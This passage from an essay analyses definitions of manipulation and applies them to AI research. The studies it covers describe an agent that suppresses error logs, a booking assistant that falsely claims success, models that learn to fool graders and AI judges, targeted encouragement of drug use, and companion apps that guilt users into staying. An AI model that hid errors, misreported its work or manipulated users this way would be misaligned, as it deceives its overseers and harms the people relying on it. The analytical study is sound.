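2. A grader says which of two answers is better.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score $r(x, y)$. The predicted probability that the grader prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1.
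4. Engineers train the original model to maximise $\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model's initial policy $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its size.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards. $R^*$ is what we really want, such as a correct program. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a grader with limited time, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic score used in training. $R^{\text{human}}$ approximates $R^*$ but adds the grader's oversights and biases. $R^{\text{train}}$ approximates $R^{\text{human}}$ and inherits those weaknesses.

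Whether the model has an incentive to influence the grader depends on how ratings reach the model. If the model receives the grader's rating of each answer directly as reward, a path runs from the answer through the grader's belief to the reward, and the incentive test can be met. If the score comes from a reward model that is no longer being trained, the path from answer to score bypasses the grader's belief. The model is then rewarded for producing what graders liked in the past, and changing a grader's mind now does not increase its reward.

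### Feedback tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) discusses "feedback tampering", in which an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. The agent receives $R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta^R_t$ represents the reward function's current settings. Its designers want it to maximise $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$, where $\Theta^R_*$ represents the intended settings.

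In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the reward settings. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on two special squares. To earn the most reward, it changes them so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then pushes them all into the goal area.

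Visiting the user and stepping on the squares both change the reward function, but only the second is tampering. To separate them, Everitt and colleagues need a list of conditions the designers relied on, such as the agent not avoiding the user or touching the squares. Influence is tampering if it makes one of these conditions fail. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) shortens the definition to influencing the users who train a learned reward model. Without the conditions, the definition covers a model that earns a good rating by explaining a correct answer well.

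It is reasonable to require that a human grader can tell what the answer does. A clear explanation helps meet this requirement, while an invented quotation violates it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from "gaming", in which an agent exploits a faulty reward function without changing it. A model that exploits a finished reward model is therefore gaming it.

### An agent that hides its errors

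Graders often see only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) defines two failures that can result. In its main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a computer and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The grader sees only the log. The agent can add a few characters to its command to suppress error messages, and a failed installation then leaves the same log as no attempt.

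Suppose the penalty for hiding an error is 1, and a grader who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.

| Outcome after the drivers are in place | True return | Return as the grader sees it |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | −2 |
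| The agent stops without trying | 1 | −2 |

The grader values the silent log at −2, the average of −5 and 1. If the installation works half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible earns 3.5 on average, and the grader's estimate is also 3.5. An agent that hides errors earns 3 on average, but the grader's estimate is 4.5, so training on the grader's verdicts favours hiding errors.

To state this generally, let $G(\vec{s})$ be the true return of a run $\vec{s}$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})$ the return the grader expects given what they saw. The grader's overestimate and underestimate are

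$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})\big), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\, G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big).$$

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average apparent return, and $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\overline{E}^-(\pi)$ for the average errors. Compared with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a policy $\pi$ shows

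- **deceptive inflation** if $\overline{E}^+(\pi) > \overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$;
- **overjustification** if $\overline{E}^-(\pi) < \overline{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. It raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5.

A more suspicious grader stops the agent from hiding failures but can cause overjustification. If the grader believes that nine in ten silent logs hide a failure, it values a silent log at −4.4, which is lower than an honest failure, so the agent no longer gains by hiding one. But if the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. Stopping also leaves a silent log, which the grader rates below a visible failure. The agent therefore learns to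 attempt the installation, which gives the grader more information but serves the user worse, with an average return of −2.5.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults must appear whenever training on the grader's view selects a policy that is not truly optimal over an optimal one that does not look best. (They assume that each state of the world always looks the same to the grader.) The proof comes down to bookkeeping, since

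$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi).$$

If a policy earns less than the best one and looks better, then either the overestimates have grown or the underestimates have shrunk.

Neither definition refers to the agent's reasons for acting. A faulty logging tool that drops error messages would show deceptive inflation compared with a working one, although no one would say it was trying to fool anybody. The definitions are therefore easier to apply than the intent test, since they require only the true returns and the grader's estimates. "Deceptive" here describes an effect on the grader, and Lang and colleagues point out that other formal work on deception also requires intention.

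### More convincing, no more correct

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on people in 2024. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge 250 tasks from each model before and after RLHF, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

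| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on ratings of arguments about such passages | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
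| Programs; reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The graders were still making an effort. After RLHF, they spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterwards the evidence was relevant and the model's arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model's code became harder to read, so graders relied more on their own tests, which the code tended to pass. Its wrong programs had usually failed the first test a grader wrote, but after RLHF they could pass all of the grader's tests, even though the model's pass rate on the tests supplied with the tasks was much lower (26.8 per cent, down from 58.3 per cent). When Wen and colleagues trained models on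 true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

These graders look like victims of manipulation, but under a strict reading of the incentive test they weren't. The reward models had learned from ratings of work by other people and other models, and the programming reward was a pair of tests. The models in training therefore could not affect any grader's verdict, nor could a verdict affect their reward. The graders' false beliefs were side effects, like the pupil's fondness for the cartoon owl. This is a serious false negative, because the models learned to produce exactly what graders wrongly approve of.

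It also shows that protecting feedback from a model's influence does not remove the blind spots already in that feedback. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents with this protection. Each agent maximises the reward function people *would* have taught it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, so it cannot gain by corrupting its teachers. Wen's models were in much the same position, since their teachers had never interacted with them, and they still learned to mislead.

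The intent test does no better here. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. Guaranteeing a grader's approval would have changed nothing about the models' reward, so approval was not their reason for acting in the sense the test requires. A detector that had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to sabotage code did no better than chance on these programs. This is consistent with the models having nothing like a plan to sabotage, though detectors can fail for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues mention a looser condition from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who requires only that a manipulator aim at something and be reckless about how to get it. Wen's models fit that condition rather well, if a training objective can count as an aim.

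Noggle's 2025 mistake test and the indifference test both classify the misleading answers as manipulative, because the answers won approval by causing the grader to make mistakes and were not selected for showing the grader good reasons.

### Clear formatting on a right answer and a wrong one

A test case about formatting can keep the influence on the grader fixed and change only whether the answer is correct. In a hypothetical example, a correct answer deserves a rating of 9 and a wrong one deserves 2. When the answer is one unbroken block of text, graders can't follow it and rate it 5 whether it is correct or wrong. When it has headings and numbered steps, they rate it 9 in both cases. The model receives the rating as its reward and has learned to format its answers because doing so adds 4 points.

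Because of the formatting, the grader gives the correct answer the rating it deserves and rates the wrong answer 7 points too high. We also need to know whether the model believes the wrong answer. Under the behavioural account of belief, the model believes it if the model would have answered differently after seeing that the answer was wrong.

| Condition | Correct answer | Wrong answer the model believes | Wrong answer the model would give anyway |
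|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive test | Met | Met | Met |
| Intent test | Met | Met | Met |
| Deception test | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Mistake test (2025 version) | Not met | Met | Met |
| Harm to the grader | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Harm to whoever relies on the answer | Not met | Met | Met |

The incentive and intent tests treat all three cases alike, because the model formats its output to get a good rating in each. They would classify every clear writer who wants a good mark as a manipulator. The deception test separates an honest error from a bluff, but the mistake test does not, because the grader is wrong in both cases.

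The last two rows differ because harm conditions usually concern the target. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. By that standard, a grader on a fixed fee is not harmed by approving a bad program. A definition that requires harm to the target therefore excludes the case this section began with. It would include the case if the company docked graders' pay for mistakes, even if the program and the model stayed the same. A harm condition, if included, should cover third parties.

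Deceptive inflation gives an odd result for formatting. Suppose 90 per cent of the model's answers are correct, and compare a policy of always formatting with one of never formatting.

| | Never formats | Always formats |
|---|---|---|
| Average apparent rating | 5 | 9 |
| Average overestimate | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average underestimate | 3.6 | 0 |

The overestimate and the apparent rating both rise, so formatting qualifies as deceptive inflation. But the grader's total error falls from 3.9 to 0.7, and most people would call that helping the grader. The definition counts only overestimates, so a few wrong answers that now look better are enough to satisfy it.

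Lang and colleagues can reply that their reference is the truly optimal policy. If readable answers are worth more to users, always formatting may be the optimal policy, and no policy is inflated relative to itself. This reply works, but the difficulty is then choosing the reference, as with the baseline test. An engineer who compares this month's model with last month's will wrongly flag real improvements as inflation.

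### Finding the users who can be fooled

A model usually doesn't know who a paid grader is, but users reveal a lot about themselves, and a model that trains on their reactions can treat them differently. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model checks a user's addition and the evaluator has a suggestibility $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. If the user's sum is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. A model that can estimate $s$ therefore gets the most reward by being honest with strict evaluators, whose $s$ is below 1, and agreeing with the rest. The paper proposes to make use of this by labelling each evaluator's suggestibility during training, then telling the finished model that every evaluator is strict.

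*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn such targeting without labels. The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models as the users. In each round, the model talked to users, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained on the results.

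In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. Some rewarded encouragement and others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them, while it advised everyone else properly. Tests for sycophancy and toxic language then showed no difference from the original model. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to stop the behaviour.

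Williams and colleagues also gave the trained model two near-identical users, one gullible and one independent, and it encouraged only the gullible one. This is better evidence of intent than a single bad reply, because the model's behaviour depends on what will please the user, but it isn't proof. In its written reasoning, the model often defended manipulating the user, nearly always as being for the user's own good, but this reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. If we took it at face value, Noggle's 1996 theory would excuse the model as it excuses the sincere racist, because the model would believe encouragement was best for the user.

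The harm condition is easier to apply here than with paid graders, because the person who gives the rating also takes the drugs.

When engineers target only deception, a model may learn another way to avoid bad ratings, as a booking assistant in the same study did. Its booking tool failed, users couldn't see the failure, and the assistant got bad ratings when it admitted the problem. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, which meets the deception test. Williams and colleagues then had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. The assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The question asserts nothing false, but it still helps the assistant avoid a bad rating, and the intent and indifference tests classify it the same way as the lie.

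These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. But the argument depends only on there being a few real people who reward bad advice. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 has since shown that training partly on users' ratings can go wrong in a real product, but it did not show that the model targeted particular users.

### When every rating is correct

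Feedback can also go wrong when the grader makes no mistake. Hahm and colleagues trained a model to answer certain prompts either with good answers that kept mentioning "AI" or with poor ones that did not. The graders, mostly GPT-4.1, chose the good answers, but not because they contained the word. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one *without* "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time.

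The reward model learned the opposite. Its training data showed which answers had won but not why, and on pairs with similar content the model gave the higher score to the answer containing "AI" 76.9 per cent of the time. After RLHF, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19.4 per cent to 100 per cent. The method also amplified sexist claims, talk of self-preservation and praise for particular brands under a lighter form of optimisation, in which the system writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

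No grader acquired a false belief about which answer was better, so neither the deception test nor the mistake test applies to the ratings. Hahm and colleagues call this "alignment tampering" because the model's outputs skewed the data that trained it. By Everitt and colleagues' standard, it is tampering only if the designers were relying on quality and brand names being unrelated. They probably were, without writing it down. The incentive test does not help, since the model wrote the skewed answers before it could gain any reward from them. The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and bias, and when they removed it, the bias did not grow. It is not known how often such links arise by accident.

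The user who gets an advertisement instead of advice is the eventual victim. Manipulation of that user and manipulation of the grader are separate cases, and a definition can classify them differently.

### Graders that are AI systems

Companies increasingly use AI systems as graders because they are cheap and fast. The grader's verdict on each answer is the reward, so an answer can again earn reward by influencing the grader, which was not possible once the reward model was finished.

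In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The researchers had the correct answers, but the judge never saw them. During training, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also matched the truth less and less closely. Wen found the same pattern with people, except that here the model trained directly against the judge it fooled.

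They then added a critic, played by the same model, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. With the critic, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length.

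Comparing the case with and without the critic is a useful check on the incentive test. The original system gains by changing the judge's mind in both versions, and the critic is a second system that does too. The incentive test therefore shows no improvement when the critic is added, even though the judge is fooled less. A measure based on the judge's errors, like Lang's, does show the improvement.

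Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inter-Agent Influence* that two ideas common in definitions of manipulation, the target's awareness and autonomy, do not transfer straightforwardly to AI targets. Whether an AI system is aware of an attempt to influence it, or has autonomy to undermine, depends on unsettled questions about its experience and cognition. The paper instead classifies influence by mechanism. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, deception supplies false inputs, and coercion threatens and imposes penalties. An AI system may not suffer from a penalty, but the penalty can still disrupt its tasks or lower its scores, so a version of the pressure test still applies.

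Several of the definitions need no changes. The incentive and intent tests are about the influencer, and deceptive inflation and the baseline test compare measurable states. The deception test defines belief by behaviour, so a judge believes that a solution is correct if it accepts the solution and would have rejected it on seeing that the solution was wrong. The mistake test applies partly. A judge can have false beliefs, and one that concludes that a solution is incorrect but then votes "correct" has done something like acting against its own judgement. Inappropriate emotions are harder to attribute to a judge. Harm to the judge may be a meaningless idea, which is another reason to count harm to third parties.

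The hidden-influence test is the hardest to apply here because it depends on the target's awareness. Strudler's version may still apply, because its criterion is whether an influence works only because the target doesn't know how it works. We could tell the judge that it tends to give long answers undeserved approval, and see whether it still does. This tests what the judge does with the information, so we don't have to decide whether it is aware of anything.

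Smith's three mechanisms also miss a case. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked AI judges which of two texts was more creative, a story or a scrambled copy of it. Most of the judges that had been through further training picked the text labelled "A", whether it was the story or the scrambled copy. A model that could get its story labelled "A" would win without offering an argument, stating a falsehood or threatening anyone. The incentive test covers this case. The bypassing test covers it only if there was deliberation to bypass, and a judge that answers "A" whatever it reads may not have been deliberating.

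## Emotional appeals that contain no falsehood

A cigarette packet carries a genuine photograph of a diseased lung. Most smokers already know that smoking damages the lungs, so the photograph tells them little and works mainly by frightening or disgusting them.

- Sam is about to cancel dinner with a friend at an hour's notice, and Ana asks how Sam would feel if a friend did the same. This is an appeal to the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us.
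- A mother wants her adult son to visit for the holidays and reminds him, truthfully, that she spent last year's alone. This is a guilt trip.
- Klenk's health assistant tells a user to be ashamed of ordering a meal.

Few people would call Ana manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also expresses doubt that graphic smoking warnings are manipulative, even when they give people no new information. But guilt trips are a standard example of manipulation. The deception test doesn't explain the difference, because the mother who guilt-trips her son may cause no false belief. The hidden-influence test doesn't explain it either, because her son probably knows exactly what she is doing.

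The pressure test looks more promising, but it does not yet separate the two cases, because the son will feel bad if he stays away and Sam will feel bad about cancelling. To separate them, the test would have to count only penalties that the influencer imposes, such as sulking, and it would then miss a guilt trip by a mother who never sulks.

### Whether emotion is part of reasoning

How the bypassing test classifies these appeals depends on whether emotions can be part of rational deliberation. If they can't, the test produces serious false positives. It counts all four appeals as manipulative, along with much ordinary moral persuasion, which often works by getting people to imagine how someone else feels.

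We could instead say that emotions can be part of reasoning. A smoker who is afraid of lung disease is responding sensibly to a real danger, and Sam learns something relevant by imagining the friend's disappointment. On this view, neither the photograph nor Ana is manipulative, but the same reasoning would also excuse the mother, because her son can think about her lonely holiday and decide to visit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we then have to work out which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the question the test was supposed to answer.

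### Emotions that fit the situation

One way to sort these appeals is by Noggle's 1996 standard that emotions should suit the situation. Fear suits someone in danger, and guilt suits someone who has done wrong. On this view, a guilt trip is manipulative because it makes the target feel undeserved or excessive guilt.

In the invented pairs below, the speaker uses the same words in both versions.

| Appeal | The emotion fits | The emotion does not fit |
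|---|---|---|
| The photograph of a lung | The viewer smokes 20 cigarettes a day | The viewer smoked one cigarette ten years ago |
| "How would you feel?" | The friend has spent all afternoon cooking | The friend is hoping that Sam will cancel |
| The mother's lonely holiday | The son had promised to come and forgot | The son was in hospital |
| Shame about the meal | The user charged it to a friend without asking | The user bought a burger |

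If the appeal works, the mistake test gives different results for the two versions in every row. The incentive test gives the same result for both, because the speaker gains just as much from changing the target's feelings in each. The deception test can give different results in Ana's case, because if she knows that the friend wants to cancel, she leads Sam to believe falsely that the friend will be hurt. But the son who was in hospital may feel guilty even though he knows all the relevant facts, so in his case the emotion can be faulty without a false belief.

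An emotion can also be of the right kind but too strong. The son who forgot his promise owes his mother an apology, but he shouldn't feel so guilty that he gives up his job to live near her. An emotion can also be appropriate but irrelevant to the decision. It is appropriate to feel sad at a real photograph of a famine, but a salesman who shows it to sell life insurance is exploiting that sadness, which has no bearing on whether the customer needs a policy. Noggle's separate standard for attention covers this case, since the customer is paying too much attention to something less relevant.

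This answer is hard to apply because people disagree about which emotions are appropriate. Suppose a campaigner shows genuine footage of a slaughterhouse to someone who eats meat. Two observers may agree about everything in the film but disagree about whether horror is appropriate, because they disagree about how much animals matter. They will then also disagree about whether the campaigner is manipulating the viewer. The answer seems to describe such arguments fairly, but an engineer who wants to filter out manipulative messages would first have to take a side in the moral dispute.

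### One true story and two risks

Fear is easier to assess than guilt or horror, because we can often compare it with a measured risk. Suppose a listener feels that an activity carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious injury. Someone tells them one true story about an injury, and the risk now feels like 1 in 100. (These numbers are invented. "Felt risk" means how likely the injury seems when the listener decides what to do, whatever figure they would give if asked.)

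Write $q$ for the felt risk and $p$ for the real one. One measure of how badly the fear fits is

$$e = \left|\log_{10}\frac{q}{p}\right|,$$

so that an error of 1 means the felt risk is wrong by a factor of 10, and an error of 2 means it is wrong by a factor of 100.

| Real risk | Error before the story | Error after the story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 (100 times too high) | 3 (1,000 times too high) |
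| 1 in 10 | 2 (100 times too low) | 1 (10 times too low) |

If the real risk is 1 in 100,000, the story makes an already exaggerated fear ten times worse, and the mistake test counts it as manipulation. If the real risk is 1 in 10, the same story brings the listener closer to the truth. The listener still underestimates the risk, but the story did not cause that mistake. The baseline test gives the same result in both cases because the felt risk rises tenfold each time.

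The verdict also depends on how we measure error. With the formula above, the story helps whenever the real risk is higher than about 1 in 316, the midpoint between the two felt risks on a logarithmic scale. If we instead measure error as the difference between the felt and real risks, the threshold is about 1 in 182. If the real risk is 1 in 250, the story reduces the error by the first measure, because the felt risk goes from 4 times too low to 2.5 times too high, but increases it by the second, because the difference grows from 0.003 to 0.006.

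Ratios are a natural way to compare small probabilities, but subtracting them is also reasonable, because the harm we should expect from an activity is proportional to the probability of that harm. Two people who accept Noggle's standard and know the real risk could therefore still disagree about this story.

A public warning raises a further problem because it reaches people who perceive the risk differently. If the real risk is 1 in 100, a poster that makes everyone's perceived risk ten times higher corrects someone who started at 1 in 1,000 and misleads someone who was already right. Under a definition applied to each target separately, the same poster manipulates some passers-by and not others, though its designer can only aim for a good result overall.

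### Who judges whether an emotion fits

So far we have compared the listener's fear with the facts, which is an objective standard of the kind Hanna prefers. Noggle's 1996 theory instead uses the speaker's view of what is fitting. The two standards disagree only when the speaker is wrong about the risk. The table assumes that the speaker tells the story to frighten the listener.

| | Real risk is 1 in 100,000 | Real risk is 1 in 10 |
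|---|---|---|
| Speaker thinks it is 1 in 100,000 | Manipulation by both standards | Manipulation by the speaker's standard only |
| Speaker thinks it is 1 in 10 | Manipulation by the factual standard only | Manipulation by neither |

Under the factual standard, a doctor who frightens a patient because of an honest mistake in the statistics counts as manipulative. Under the speaker's standard, sincere alarmists do not, but someone who tries to cause a fear he thinks is excessive does, even if he happens to improve the listener's judgement. The speaker's standard therefore seems better for deciding whom to blame, and the factual standard better for protecting listeners. The factual standard is also more practical for AI systems, since we can often look up a risk more easily than we can establish what a model believes about it.

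The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter proposal by the political theorist Keith Dowding. His ideal conditions for democratic persuasion, which he does not intend as a definition of manipulation, rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share. Taken literally, this would bar a calm surgeon who has never smoked from frightening a smoker, and an AI system without feelings from appealing to any emotion. If "share" only means "consider appropriate", the condition is the same as Noggle's standard.

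Suppose a warning photograph makes a smoker more afraid than the evidence justifies, and the smoker quits. The fear is faulty by the factual standard, but it probably serves the smoker's interests. Because Barnhill's definition includes a condition about self-interest, it may not count the photograph as manipulative.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have to decide which emotional appeals their models may make. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, reorganised this guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

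Human agency distinguishes our four appeals better than honesty does, since all four can be truthful. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A true story helps someone understand a risk if it corrects an underestimate, but hinders their understanding if it inflates an already exaggerated fear. On this reading, applying the value gives the same verdicts as the mistake test.

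The shaming assistant is harder to classify. Agency and care both seem to count against it, but faithfulness to human intent would count in its favour if the user had asked for harsh comments about their diet. We can't tell from the names of these values which should take priority.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes the related complaint that many of the spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Matched pairs in which the same frightening story is acceptable at one level of risk and unacceptable at another would help, by showing that the story is acceptable only if the fear fits the risk.

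Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and easier to evaluate, and thinks they make most sense when errors are severe or individual judgement may not be reliable enough. A rule against all appeals to fear would be easy to check, but it would forbid the smoking warning. A model using judgement can allow the warning and reject the undeserved guilt trip. However, this approach relies on the model's own view of what fits, so it shares the weakness of the speaker's standard, since a model that is wrong about a risk may sincerely frighten people too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

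### Counting manipulative cues

Google DeepMind's researchers tried to measure manipulation partly by looking for it in a model's replies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100. Some then read cards that favoured one side, while others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards they rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

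The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of persuading people towards one side. In one condition, they also told it to use manipulative cues. In the other, they instead told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

They looked for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against an out-group
- making people doubt those around them, or institutions such as the media
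- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The list applies something like Noggle's standard to fear but not to guilt. An appeal to fear counts as a cue only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so an accurate smoking warning doesn't count. An appeal to guilt counts if it makes people feel that they have acted wrongly or harmed others, whether or not they have. Ana's question to Sam could count, even if the friend has spent all afternoon cooking.

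Another AI model searched the public policy conversations for these cues.

| Public policy studies | Told to use cues | Given only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% |
| Odds of strengthening an opinion | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Odds of changing sides | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Odds of signing a petition | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Odds of donating | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The odds are relative to people who read the cards, so 1 would mean no difference. The model used cues more than three times as often when told to, but the researchers found no significant difference in outcomes between the two AI conditions. Instructions to manipulate did affect some outcomes elsewhere. In the health studies, for example, the odds of changing sides were 1.42 with the instructions and 0.79 without them. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether the cues caused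 the difference.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are correlations. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

These results mean that we can't use the number of cues to estimate how much a model changes people's minds. The baseline test, which measures only that change, would treat the two policy conditions much alike. The results don't refute a definition based on cues, because the paper holds that manipulation wrongs people as a process, whether or not it succeeds. Noggle's 1996 theory likewise counts failed attempts as manipulation.

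A more basic problem with judging manipulation from the text alone is that the injury story reads the same whether the real risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. A judge that sees only the transcript needs outside information about the risk and some indication of how frightened the listener was to begin with. DeepMind's AI judge was 94.8 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57.3 per cent accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones. When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult replies, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training the judge further may not help much if people don't agree on what it should look for.

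A transcript without cues can also mislead. In the policy condition without instructions to use cues, the chatbot secretly argued for one side, yet participants rated the statement that it gave a "balanced and objective perspective" 3.70 out of 5 on average. Many of them apparently had a false belief about the chatbot, much as Bob did about Anna when she left out inconvenient facts.

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

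Companion apps offer conversation with an AI character that acts as a friend or partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They ran this test 200 times on each of six apps.

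| App | Farewells that met with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 31.2 per cent with Flourish, a wellness app, and 37.4 per cent without it. The most common tactic, about a third of the total, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the companion would suffer, demanding an answer, and hinting at something the user would miss. In some replies, the companion acted as if the user needed its permission to leave.

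Some of these replies may be part of a story. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a user who picks a possessive character may expect possessive lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama isn't wrong at all. Fiction is a weaker excuse when the line also keeps a real person from leaving.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

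| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterwards (seconds) | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| There is "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 |

The paper reports that engagement rose up to 14-fold, but only the number of messages rose by nearly that much, and time spent rose about sixfold at most. Staying another minute or so is not a great harm in itself, though it could add up for someone who uses an app daily.

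Jessie's promise of one more thing was the most effective reply and one of the least dishonest. It worked by making people curious, and whether that curiosity was warranted depends on what the companion says next. If the companion reminds the user of a medical appointment, the curiosity was warranted and the promise does not meet the mistake test. If the companion has only small talk to offer, the user has overestimated what they would miss, and the promise meets the test. The indifference test classifies both versions as manipulative if the app chose the line because it keeps people talking.

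The guilt-inducing replies also kept people in the conversation, but the statistical analysis found no sign that guilt or enjoyment was the reason. People who felt angrier wrote more but did not stay longer, and many others were being polite. The researchers examined later messages from participants who had kept writing, and 75.4 per cent of these participants said again that they wanted to leave.

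This case is hard to classify with the mistake test. Anger seems a fitting response to a companion that won't accept a goodbye, and a polite reply is not obviously a mistake either. Under Noggle's 2025 account, staying could count as acting against one's own judgement, but someone who stays to complain may think the complaint is worth making. Under the 1996 theory, the attempt can still count as manipulative if somebody meant to cause undeserved guilt. If nobody did, and the app only learned that such lines keep users talking, the incentive test covers the case, but both versions of Noggle's theory may miss it.

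## Feeds that maximise engagement

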